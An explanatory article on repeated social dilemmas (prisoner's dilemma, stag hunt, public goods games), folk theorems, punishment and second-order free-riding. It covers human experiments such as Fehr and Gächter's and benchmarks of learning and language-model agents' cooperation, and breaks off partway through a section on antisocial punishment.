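# Punishing defectors and choosing among equilibria in repeated social dilemmas: tests of whether learning agents can cooperate

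## What is an iterated social dilemma, and why give one to learning agents?

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting (not cooperating), although everyone would be better off if all cooperated than if all defected. Arms races and overgrazed commons are common examples. The dilemma is iterated when the same players face it repeatedly, so a player's actions now can change how the others treat that player later. Economists have had people play such games for decades. AI researchers now do the same with learning agents to see whether the agents learn to cooperate, whether they deter defectors, and whether the outcome is good for the group.

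The practical worry behind these tests is that software agents increasingly act for different owners whose interests only partly overlap. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that needs to cross several busy lanes and another that could make room, each serving its own passenger. Agents that each serve their owner well can together produce traffic that no owner wants. A small game is much simpler than real traffic, but the experimenter knows in advance what the agents would score if they cooperated fully, and can measure how far short they fall.

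### The three basic games

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each combination of choices gives each player a payoff, a number that stands for how good the outcome is for that player. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, used the following numbers (they are the row player's payoffs, and the other player faces the same table):

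| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 2 |

A player who defects gets 4 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 rather than 1 if the other defects, so a player gets more by defecting whatever the other does. Yet if both defect, they get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Welfare, the total payoff of all players, is 6 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect.

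Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. A strategy is a complete plan of play, which is a single move in a one-round game and a rule that gives a move for every possible history in a repeated game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed the puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950, seem to have taken it as a counterexample to the claim that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S create the dilemma, where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. For repeated play, researchers often add the condition 2R > T + S, so that taking turns at exploiting each other does not beat steady cooperation.

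The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of *n* players receives *y* tokens, contributes some of them (*g* for short) to a common pool and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally, whoever contributed, so that every token in the pool returns a fixed amount *a* to each player:

payoff of player *i* = *y* − *g*ᵢ + *a* × (sum of all contributions), where *a* < 1 < *na*

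Because *a* is below 1, a contributor gets back less than the token she gave up. Because *na* is above 1, the group gets back more. The economists Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave four players 20 tokens each and set *a* at 0.4, which amounts to multiplying the pool by 1.6. If every player contributes either everything or nothing, the payoffs are these:

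| Contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Free-riding means benefiting from others' cooperation without contributing. Whatever the others do, a player who switches from contributing to free-riding gains 12 tokens and reduces the other three players' combined earnings by 24. If only two of the four players contribute, those two earn 16 tokens each, less than the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed.

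The stag hunt goes back to a story of Rousseau's, in which hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can run off after a hare. Skyrms's payoffs for two hunters are:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

Here a hunter has no temptation to exploit a cooperator, since hunting stag together yields 4 and hunting hare yields only 3. But each hunter does best by matching the other's choice, so there are two Nash equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. With these payoffs, a hunter should go for the stag only if the chance that the other does so exceeds three quarters. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, gives a version adapted from Hume in which two men sit side by side in a boat with one oar each, and a man who rows alone only turns it in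 circles.

### Two ways to fail, and what repetition does to them

Two hunters who both catch hares and two prisoners who both defect miss a better outcome for different reasons. Jesse Clifton (2020) calls the two reasons to defect greed and fear in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk. Greed is T − R, the amount a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and fear is P − S, the amount a player avoids losing by defecting against a defector. Both equal 1 in the prisoner's dilemma above, while in the stag hunt greed is −1 and fear is 3.

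Clifton calls a game a social dilemma if either quantity is positive (and mutual cooperation is good enough), so the stag hunt counts as one. There is a case for the narrower usage, in which defection must pay even against cooperators, because the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma call for different remedies. In a stag hunt, talk may be enough. As Dafoe and colleagues point out, a hunter who believably announces "stag" gives the partner a reason to hunt stag, which in turn gives the hunter a reason to keep his word. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate achieves nothing, because a partner who believes it can get 4 by defecting.

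Repetition partly turns the first problem into the second. Suppose the chance of another round after each one, called the continuation probability δ, is 0.6. The game then lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Skyrms compares a strategy that always defects with Trigger, which cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for good. Two Trigger players each earn 3 a round, or 7.5 in total on average. A constant defector who meets Trigger earns 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round. With 1.5 later rounds on average, its expected total is 7.

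| | Partner plays Trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | 7.5 | 4 |
| **Always defect** | 7 | 5 |

This is a stag hunt. Greed has dropped from 1 to −0.5, because exploiting a Trigger player now loses more in later rounds than it gains in the first. Fear is still 1, and would be at any value of δ, because a Trigger player loses to a defector only in the first round. So repetition can remove the temptation to exploit a partner, but each player still needs a reason to trust the other. Below a δ of 0.5 the temptation remains, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Even at 0.6, a player who thinks the partner equally likely to follow either strategy does better by defecting, expecting 6 from constant defection and 5.75 from Trigger. With these payoffs, δ has to exceed two thirds before that player would choose Trigger.

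The word "partly" is also there because real repeated games offer far more than two strategies. The folk theorems, a family of results in game theory, show that repetition can make a great many outcomes stable, and players may disagree about which is best. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, stresses this point. For instance, a patient player may put up with a partner who defects every third round, since an average payoff of 2⅓ still beats 2. This arrangement is stable but favors the partner, who has no reason to change it.

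### What groups add to pairs

A player who cooperates and gets a poor payoff knows whom to blame in a pair, but in a group may have no way to tell. In the version of Fehr and Gächter's experiment without punishment, players learned only the group's total contribution. A player who put in 20 and saw a total of 60 could not tell whether one of the others gave nothing or two of them gave half.

Even with full information, withdrawing cooperation hurts other cooperators as well as defectors. In the row of the four-player table with one free-rider, the free-rider earns 44 and the three contributors earn 24 each. If one contributor stops in protest, the free-rider drops to 36, but the two remaining contributors also drop, to 16, while the protester rises to 36. To the other players, the protest looks the same as free-riding, and it earns the same payoff.

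Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2016), in *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem*, argue that reciprocity works well in pairs but often fails in groups because it is unclear how to reciprocate when the other players have acted differently. Suppose three players can each contribute up to 10, and two give 10 while the third gives nothing. In the next round, each contributor could give 10 to match the other contributor, 0 to match the free-rider, or 5 as a compromise. If one gives 5 and the other gives 0, the first is hurt by a fellow reciprocator. Well-meaning players therefore face a coordination problem as well as the original dilemma.

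To test the idea, they had 168 students play in groups of four for 20 rounds, with the usual multiplier of 1.6. In one condition, a common ceiling on contributions started low, rose by a step whenever everybody met it, and otherwise fell to the lowest contribution of the last round. Average total profit was 2,643 points, against 2,274 in the ordinary game. When the same target was only advisory, profit was 2,280, about the same as in the ordinary game. The result fits the argument, but a binding ceiling also limits how much anyone can lose to a free-rider, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from coordinating the reciprocators.

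One alternative is a sanction that affects only the offender, such as a fine that the punisher pays to impose. This creates a further temptation to let someone else do the punishing. In the four-player example, if one player fines a free-rider who then starts cooperating, the punisher and the two players who paid nothing towards the fine each gain 8 extra tokens a round. Cooperating while leaving the cost of punishment to others is called second-order free-riding.

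Larger groups sometimes do better, however. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* cites a 1994 study by Isaac, Walker and Williams in which groups of 40 and 100 provided the public good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10 when each contributed token returned 0.3 to every member. With a return of 0.75, group size made no significant difference. The larger groups may have done better partly because, at a return of 0.3, a token is worth a total of 1.2 to a group of 4 and 30 to a group of 100. Adding players at a fixed return changes both the benefit of cooperating and its difficulty, so researchers comparing group sizes need to state which one they held constant.

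### What it means for an agent to learn

Two quite different kinds of agent appear in these tests, and "learned to cooperate" means something different for each.

A reinforcement learner typically starts without any knowledge of the game. At each step it observes a state (in a repeated dilemma, perhaps the previous moves), takes an action and receives a reward, usually the payoff. Over many rounds its policy, the rule that takes it from states to actions, shifts towards whatever brought more reward. One of the simplest methods that Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, describe is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action *a* in state *s*, and after each step it updates the estimate:

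Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts, much like δ. With γ at 0, the learner considers only the current round, which favours defection in a prisoner's dilemma. With γ close to 1, it can in principle discover that defecting now lowers its later reward, provided that its partners respond to defection in ways that lower it.

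The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes that the environment doesn't change. When an agent's partners are also learning, its environment changes as they do, a difficulty that Du and colleagues call non-stationarity. An agent that ends up defecting may have learned correctly from partners who were acting more or less at random early in training.

A language-model agent, by contrast, has most of its behaviour in place before the game starts, because training on a very large body of text, and then on further examples and feedback, has already set the model's parameters. In the usual experiment, the researcher explains the rules in words, adds a record of the earlier rounds and asks for a move. Only that text changes from one round to the next. The agent may start defecting after a partner defects, and within the conversation this is learning from experience. But the payoffs do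 not change the model's parameters, and the adjustment disappears when the conversation ends unless a record is stored. A sensible strategy may also owe little to the payoffs and come instead from the training text, which very probably includes discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. Some researchers do train language models further on the rewards of a game, and those models learn in both senses, through changes to their parameters and through the text of the conversation.

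### From Axelrod's tournaments to cooperative AI

These tests grew out of earlier tournaments that involved no learning. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. It won again in a second, larger tournament whose entrants knew the results of the first. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner within a match, because it defects only in reply, but it won on total score by doing fairly well with many partners. Dafoe and colleagues, drawing on Axelrod, describe it as nice (it cooperates at first), provocable (it answers defection), forgiving (it returns to cooperation when its partner does) and clear enough for others to understand.

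Those are attractive traits, but tit-for-tat's rank depended partly on which other programs people had submitted. Each match also had only two players, which avoided the difficulties that arise in groups.

The best-known research on game-playing AI is on chess, Go and poker. With two players, these are zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They are convenient to study because their equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. Any one of them guarantees a player a certain result whatever the opponent does, so it hardly matters which equilibrium the player chooses. But the players also have no reason to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues used citation patterns to estimate how far this focus had skewed the field. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10 to 15 per cent of citations of multi-agent work were to games of pure conflict, compared with 2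 per cent in economics papers and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research.

By 2020 some groups had begun to train reinforcement learners in sequential social dilemmas, where cooperating takes a course of behaviour rather than a single move. Two research agendas published that year gave such work a wider purpose. Clifton's, in January, concerned catastrophic failures of cooperation between very powerful AI systems, including destructive conflict and extortion. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, in December, proposed a field that would shift attention from zero-sum games to social dilemmas. The paper distinguished this field from alignment, which tries to make a machine's preferences match what its human principal intends. Cooperative AI takes the preferences as given and studies how agents with different principals can do well together, since even a perfectly aligned agent may free-ride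 on others. The paper also argued for starting early, because cooperation depends heavily on precedent and established norms, and AI systems deployed across society could lock in a poor equilibrium before anyone had looked for a better one.

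## Why can repeated play make cooperation stable, and why does it also allow bad outcomes?

The folk theorem describes which outcomes repeated play can sustain. Game theorists worked it out in the 1950s, and it got its name because it was widely known among them before anyone published it. It applies to games in which another round is always possible. If the players are patient enough (if δ, the continuation probability, is close enough to 1), then any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold her down to can be the average result of an equilibrium.

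In the public goods game, the worst the others can do to a player is to contribute nothing. In Fehr and Gächter's four-player version, she can still guarantee herself 20 a round by keeping her own tokens. The theorem therefore covers every achievable set of payoffs in which all four players average more than 20. That includes full cooperation, which gives each player 32, but also outcomes in which each gets only 21, barely more than if nobody contributed.

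Rasmusen (1992) points out that the exact result depends on how one defines "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium". Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, covered outcomes that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. His players cooperate until somebody deviates and then play that equilibrium forever. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, also covered outcomes that are worse for some players than the one-round equilibrium, down to the minimum that the others can force on them. This extension makes no difference in the public goods game, because each player already gets the minimum of 20 when nobody contributes, so no threat is harsher than Friedman's.

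### How patient the players have to be

In the public goods game, Friedman's threat becomes a strategy called grim trigger, in which a player contributes everything until anyone defects and then never contributes again. Skyrms's Trigger is the two-player case. To see when grim trigger keeps cooperation stable, suppose everyone else plays it and one player considers free-riding.

Count payoffs in units of one player's endowment, and let *r* be the multiplier on the pool. If all *n* players contribute, each receives *r*. If nobody does, each keeps 1. A player who free-rides while the other *n* − 1 contribute keeps her 1 and also receives *r*(*n* − 1)/*n* from the pool. Her gain in that round is

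1 + *r*(*n* − 1)/*n* − *r* = 1 − *r*/*n*.

In every later round she gets 1 where she could have had *r*, a loss of *r* − 1. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). So she does at least as well by contributing if

(*r* − 1) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − *r*/*n*,

and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*n* − *r*) / (*r*(*n* − 1)).

With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, the threshold is 0.5. This matches the token payoffs, where a defector gains 12 tokens at once (44 instead of 32) but loses 12 in each later round (20 instead of 32). The threat therefore deters her if she expects at least one later round on average.

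The threshold for δ is 0.25 for two players and about 0.58 for ten, and it never exceeds 1/*r*, or 0.625, however large the group grows. The first few extra players therefore matter, but after that group size alone makes little difference. With δ at 0.65, a game lasts just under three rounds on average, and grim trigger could in principle sustain full contribution among a million players.

This calculation holds the multiplier fixed as the group grows. If each contributed token instead returns 0.4 to every member, larger groups need less patience, and the threshold for ten players is 0.17. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, cite standard models of competing firms in which the threshold also falls as the number of firms rises. They conclude that there is no general theoretical relationship between group size and the patience cooperation requires.

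### Errors and poor monitoring

Under grim trigger, though, one slip ends cooperation for good, so the million players would have to be flawless. Suppose that a player who means to contribute fails to do so 1% of the time, through a slip or a lost message. (Reinforcement learners do something similar on purpose during training, when they try random actions to see what happens.) Over ten rounds, four players have 40 chances to slip, and the probability that none of them does is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. Twenty players have 200 chances, and the probability drops to about 0.13.

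Errors also weaken the incentive to cooperate while cooperation lasts, because a player has less to lose if it is likely to collapse anyway. An error finishes off cooperation just as the end of the game would. The chance that cooperation survives into the next round is therefore δ × 0.99ⁿ, and this product, not δ itself, has to reach the threshold. With a multiplier of 1.6, this gives:

| Players | δ needed without errors | δ needed with 1% errors | Chance of ten rounds without an error |
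|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.62 | impossible | 0.01 |

With 49 or more players, no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation under grim trigger. So large groups are fragile under this strategy mainly because they contain more people who can defect by mistake.

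Cooperation also depends on what players can observe, though less so when their information is exact. Grim trigger punishes everybody, so players don't need to know who defected. Even if they see only the total contribution, they can tell that someone held back.

When the total is also noisy, a low figure may mean that somebody free-rode or that it fell by chance, so the group has to choose between sometimes punishing innocent players and letting some free-riders go unpunished. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) proved that the folk theorem can still hold with noisy public signals, provided there are combinations of actions from which deviations by different players never produce the same pattern of signals. Players could then work out statistically who deviated and punish that player. Full contribution with a noisy total doesn't meet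 this condition, because the total falls by the same amount whoever stops contributing.

### Threats that players would carry out

A threat deters only if the others believe it. A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that the players would not want to carry out, because if the threat works, nobody defects and they never have to. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points reached only after someone deviates.

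Grim trigger's threat is credible because, once a defection has occurred, each player expects the others never to contribute again. Anyone who contributed anyway would lose 12 tokens without changing what the others do. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same argument in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of language-model agents in social dilemmas, to prove that, for any number of players, if everyone prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, grim trigger makes that outcome subgame-perfect for a high enough δ.

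Tit-for-tat succeeded in Axelrod's tournaments, but it is usually not subgame-perfect. In Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma with δ at 0.6, a tit-for-tat player whose partner has just defected for the first time does better to overlook the defection. If the player retaliates, the two will take turns defecting, and the player can expect 4, then 1, then 4 and so on, for a total of about 7.2. If the player overlooks the defection, both go back to cooperating and the player can expect 7.5. Two tit-for-tat players are in Nash equilibrium at this δ, but neither would want to carry out the threat to retaliate. With these payoffs, the strategy is subgame-perfect only when δ is exactly one half.

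Punishing can also hurt the punisher more than the target. Fudenberg and Maskin construct a two-player game in which the punisher loses 2 in every round spent holding a defector to a payoff of 0. The punisher will do this only under threat of a longer punishment for refusing. Whoever must deliver that longer punishment needs the threat of an even longer one, and so on. If players value future payoffs even slightly less than present ones, these threats eventually fail, because payoffs in distant rounds matter too little to deter anyone.

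Fudenberg and Maskin give players a reason to carry out punishments that also hurt the punisher. In two-player games, both players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds, restart the count if either stops early, and then return to cooperating. In larger groups, the others punish the defector for a while and afterwards receive slightly more than they otherwise would. This works only if the group can reward the punishers without rewarding the defector equally. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players always receive identical payoffs, so this is impossible and the folk theorem fails. In the public goods game, punishers need no separate reward, because they punish by withholding contributions, which saves them money. If they must instead pay to fine a defector, they again need a reason to punish.

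Grim trigger's threat may also not be credible if the players can talk. After one defection, the four players each get 20 tokens a round forever when they could each have 32, so all of them, including the defector, would gain by agreeing to resume cooperation. A player who expects that agreement has little reason not to defect in the first place. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, showed that in many games this prospect strictly limits how much cooperation players can sustain. Communication can therefore make cooperation harder to enforce, even though it helps players start cooperating.

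### More forgiving punishments

Punishment usually doesn't need to be as severe as grim trigger to deter defection. The group can instead stop contributing for *k* rounds after a defection and then resume. In the four-player game, a defector gains 12 tokens and loses 12 in each punishment round that takes place, so the threat deters defection if δ + δ² + … + δᵏ is at least 1. One round of punishment is not enough for any δ below 1. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54, compared with 0.50 for punishment that never ends. The threat is still credible because no player gains by contributing while nobody else does.

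Two-round punishments thus require slightly more patience than grim trigger but make cooperation much more robust. At an error rate of 1%, a group of four players slips about once every 25 rounds. Each slip interrupts cooperation for two rounds under two-round punishments, but ends it permanently under grim trigger. A group of twenty slips about every five or six rounds, so two-round punishments would take up more than a quarter of its rounds, and would deter defection only if δ were at least 0.84. Clifton, who discusses how to build punishment into learning agents, considers grim trigger an extremely dangerous way to promote cooperation and suggests training agents to use milder punishments modelled on tit-for-tat.

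But tit-for-tat has trouble with errors too. If one of two tit-for-tat players slips, they take turns defecting until somebody slips again, and average 2.5 a round instead of 3. A group must also agree on which version of tit-for-tat to play. Under the strict rule "contribute if everyone contributed last round", a single slip makes everyone stop, and nobody ever has a reason to restart, as under grim trigger. Four players might instead contribute as long as at least two of the other three did. This looser rule survives a slip, but it also lets one player free-ride permanently, earning 44 a round while the other three keep contributing and earn 24 each. To tolerate accidents without tolerating free-riders, the players have to keep track of who defected and how often.

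### Why a known last round is a problem

This assumes that another round is always possible. If the players know that round 20 is the last, no one can punish a defection in it, so rational players all free-ride. Nothing they do in round 19 can then affect round 20, so they free-ride in round 19 as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for nobody ever to contribute, however many rounds there are.

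The argument needs a one-round game with a single equilibrium. In a repeated stag hunt, players can credibly promise to hunt stag in the last round if all has gone well and hare if it has not. Fudenberg and Maskin note that even in the prisoner's dilemma, experiments suggest that people often cooperate when the number of rounds is large but finite. One explanation is that players aren't sure their partners are rational. If there is a small chance that a partner will reward cooperation and punish defection however many rounds remain, even a selfish player may do well to cooperate until near the end. But this explanation rules out very few outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, in games with two players, they could approximate practically every outcome the folk theorem allows in an endless game by choosing the right kind of irrationality, at a probability as small as one likes.

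The evidence on how much a known ending matters to people in public goods games is mixed. According to *Intelligence promotes cooperation in long-term interaction*, an experiment published in 2014 found no significant difference between games with a fixed and an uncertain end, while Lugovskyy and colleagues (2017) found significantly more cooperation in four-player groups when the end was uncertain. Many laboratory experiments tell players when the game will end, but *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* notes that this is unlike most human interactions.

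Researchers testing AI agents can describe a game of uncertain length but run a fixed number of rounds. Tewolde and colleagues told their language models that the game had a continuation probability of 0.8, then ran 15 rounds every time. They weighted each round's score by the chance that the described game would have lasted that long. This avoids the variation caused by random endings while keeping the score consistent with the incentives described to the models. A plain average over the 15 rounds would have given later rounds too much weight.

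### Stable arrangements that are bad for the group

The threats that sustain full cooperation can sustain worse outcomes just as well. In the four-player game, suppose everyone expects contributions of 10 tokens instead of 20 and plays grim trigger against anyone who gives less. A defector now gains 6 tokens and loses 6 in each later round. Both amounts are half what they are when everyone contributes 20, so the threshold is still 0.5. The threshold is also the same when everyone contributes a single token, so that outcome is as stable as full cooperation.

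Other arrangements need more patience but are just as stable once δ is high enough. Players might contribute only in alternate rounds, for no good reason, or three players might support a fourth who never contributes. Each of the three could save 12 tokens by stopping, but would then lose the 4 tokens a round that they earn above what they would get with no cooperation. They will therefore keep contributing if they expect at least three more rounds.

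| Arrangement, enforced by grim trigger | Average payoff per round | Welfare | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute 20 | 32 each | 128 | 0.50 |
| Three contribute 20, one contributes nothing | 24 for three, 44 for one | 116 | 0.75 |
| All contribute 10 | 26 each | 104 | 0.50 |
| All contribute 20 in alternate rounds | 26 each | 104 | 0.71 |
| All contribute 1 | 20.6 each | 82.4 | 0.50 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 each | 80 | any |

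Universal free-riding, the last row, needs no threat to sustain it. If nobody else will ever contribute, a contributor only loses tokens, so free-riding by everyone is a subgame-perfect equilibrium at every δ. Making players more patient adds cooperative equilibria but never removes this one. If players can fine each other, they can push someone's payoff below 20 and so sustain outcomes that are worse for everyone than no cooperation.

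The folk theorem identifies which outcomes could last if players already expected them. It doesn't establish how players come to expect one outcome rather than another, or whether a learner that starts from random play will ever reach a good one.

Experiments show that people may not cooperate even when cooperation could be stable. Martínez-Martínez and Normann had students play dilemmas in groups of two, three, four, six and nine, with payoffs chosen so that the threshold for cooperation was the same in every group. Each game lasted a minute on average, and players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment while seeing what proportion of the group was cooperating. The instructions compared the game to one with a continuation probability of about 0.998, far above the threshold, but cooperation still fell as groups grew. Martínez-Martínez and Normann favour the explanation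 that cooperating in a larger group is riskier, even when it would be stable, because it means relying on more people. *Intelligence promotes cooperation in long-term interaction* describes an earlier experiment by Sell and Wilson (1999), in which a higher δ increased contributions only when the experimenters required participants to play grim trigger, not when participants had to find their own strategy.

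Tewolde and colleagues found a similar shortfall in language models. They had six models released in 2024 and 2025 play a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, in every combination of models. The threshold for grim trigger in this game is 0.5, below the 0.8 that the models were told. Universal free-riding pays each agent 1 per round and full cooperation pays 1.5. The agents averaged 1.166, a third of the possible gain. The folk theorem allows 1, 1.5 or nearly anything in between, so it can't explain why the agents got that average.

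## Who pays to punish free-riders?

Fehr and Gächter point out that players in the ordinary public goods game can punish a free-rider only by defecting themselves, which also hurts everyone who still contributes. Many tests therefore add a second stage to each round.

After contributing, the players see how much each gave, and each may spend tokens to reduce any other player's payoff. Commonly, each token spent takes 3 from the target. The fine doesn't reduce the other contributors' payoffs. It also can't be mistaken for free-riding, because the punisher loses tokens by imposing it, but this means that some player must be willing to lose them.

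### The price of deterrence

A lone free-rider in the four-player game earns 44 tokens, 12 more than she would by contributing. Spending 4 tokens on fining her only cancels that gain, so the other players must spend 5 to make free-riding worse for her than contributing. If she then contributes fully for one round, each of the other three earns 8 tokens more than if she had kept free-riding. A player who paid for the whole fine is 3 tokens ahead after that round, and the two who paid nothing are 8 ahead.

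So a player earns more by letting others pay to punish, which is called second-order free-riding, but in a group of four the problem is fairly mild. Even a selfish player would pay the 5 tokens if she were sure that nobody else would and expected the free-rider to contribute for at least one round afterwards. But the three potential punishers may each wait for another to pay, leaving the free-rider unpunished.

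In a group of ten with the same multiplier of 1.6, each contributed token returns only 0.16 to each player. A player gains 16.8 tokens by free-riding, and deterring this costs 6. Each round in which the former free-rider contributes returns 3.2 tokens to each of the other nine players, or 28.8 in total. After one such round, a lone punisher is still down 2.8 tokens. If she expects only one such round, she does better not to punish, even if nobody else will.

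| Players | Gain from free-riding | Fine tokens needed | Gain to each other player per reformed round | Reformed rounds before a lone punisher recovers her cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 16.8 | 6 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 19.7 | 7 | 0.32 | 22 |

The cost of deterrence hardly changes as the group grows, but the punisher's share of the benefit shrinks towards zero. This again follows from holding the multiplier fixed. If each token returned 0.4 to every member, the first row would apply to a group of any size. The price of the fine also matters. If a fine token took only 1 token from its target, deterring one free-rider in a group of four would cost 13 tokens, and a lone punisher would need two rounds of the reformed free-rider's contributions to recover them.

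Fines also lower welfare. A 5-token fine destroys 20 tokens, 5 of the punisher's and 15 of the target's. A reformed free-rider adds 12 tokens to the group's total each round, so the group takes two rounds to recover the loss. If the fine changes nobody's behaviour, the group never recovers it. The threat of a fine destroys no tokens if nobody ever has to carry it out.

### What people do when they can fine each other

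If the players are selfish and know which round is the last, standard theory predicts that nobody will pay to fine another player. A player who punished in the last round would lose tokens and gain nothing, so nobody would do it. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn, as it does for contributions.

Fehr and Gächter designed their experiment to test this prediction. At the University of Zurich, 112 students from fields other than economics played in groups of four, with fines for ten rounds and without fines for ten. They knew the number of rounds in advance. Some groups stayed together throughout ("partners"), while in other sessions a computer formed new groups after every round ("strangers"). The screen listed the others' contributions in a random order each time, so nobody could build a reputation or pursue a particular person across rounds.

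Their fine differed slightly from the one above. Each punishment point took a tenth of the target's earnings for the round, and the price per point rose with the number of points a player assigned. Three points were enough to cancel a lone free-rider's gain. They cost 4 tokens if one player assigned all three, and 3 if three players assigned one each.

| Average contribution (out of 20) | Without fines | With fines |
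|---|---|---|
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

The prediction fails most clearly in the last round. Among partners, 82.5% contributed everything in the last round with fines, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without them. Strangers also gave more with fines, but they never settled on a common amount. Only 14% of them chose the most common last-round contribution, 15 tokens.

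The players aimed their points mainly at low contributors. A partner who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average, enough to take about two thirds of her earnings for the round. When partners fined someone who had given less than 20 tokens, that person gave more in the next round 89% of the time, and the average rise was 4.6 tokens. But that rise earns each of the others only about 1.8 tokens a round, far less than the 8 they would gain if someone who gave nothing began giving all 20.

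At first, the groups earned less with fines than without them. Partners earned more with fines from the fourth round on, and strangers only in the last two rounds. By the final round, partners earned roughly 20% more with fines and strangers roughly 10% more, partly because cooperation had declined in the games without fines. A much shorter experiment would have found that fines raised contributions but lowered earnings.

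The strangers' behaviour bears most directly on second-order free-riding, because a stranger who reforms a free-rider mostly benefits that person's next partners. In a second experiment, published in 2002, Fehr and Gächter made sure that no two people met twice. People still paid to punish, and cooperation again thrived only when fines were available, breaking down otherwise. Sigmund (2007), in *Punish or perish*, notes that average income was usually lower in the rounds with fines, though.

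Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment and attributed it to anger at free-riders. If they are right, people overcome the second-order problem partly because they want to punish, whether or not they profit from it. A reinforcement learner whose only reward is its payoff has no such motive. The human results are therefore evidence of what fines can achieve when someone is willing to pay for them, but much weaker evidence that a payoff-maximising learner would punish.

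### When people can choose their group

Fehr and Gächter's participants could not choose whether fines were available. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let 84 people, in populations of 12, choose repeatedly between a community with sanctions and one without. Both communities multiplied contributions by 1.6. In the community with sanctions, a member could pay 1 token either to take 3 tokens from another member or to give that member 1.

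People were reluctant to join the sanctioning community at first, but by the final rounds about 93% of participants belonged to it and 86% were contributing heavily. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports these human figures for comparison with its own results from language models. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven laboratories in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*. The result met all their preregistered criteria in five laboratories and was weaker, but in the same direction, in the other two.

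This is good evidence that people will come to accept a system of sanctions they could easily leave. It is less clear how much of the success was due to fines, since members could also reward each other, although they used fines more. The second-order problem may also have faded as the community grew more cooperative, because when almost everybody contributes there is hardly anyone to fine, and a member who never punishes saves very little.

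### Fines against cooperators

So far players have mostly fined free-riders, but the rules don't require that. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the four-player game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, including Boston, Copenhagen, Riyadh and Muscat. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with fines and ten without. Each token spent on a fine took 3 from its target, and nobody learned who had fined them.

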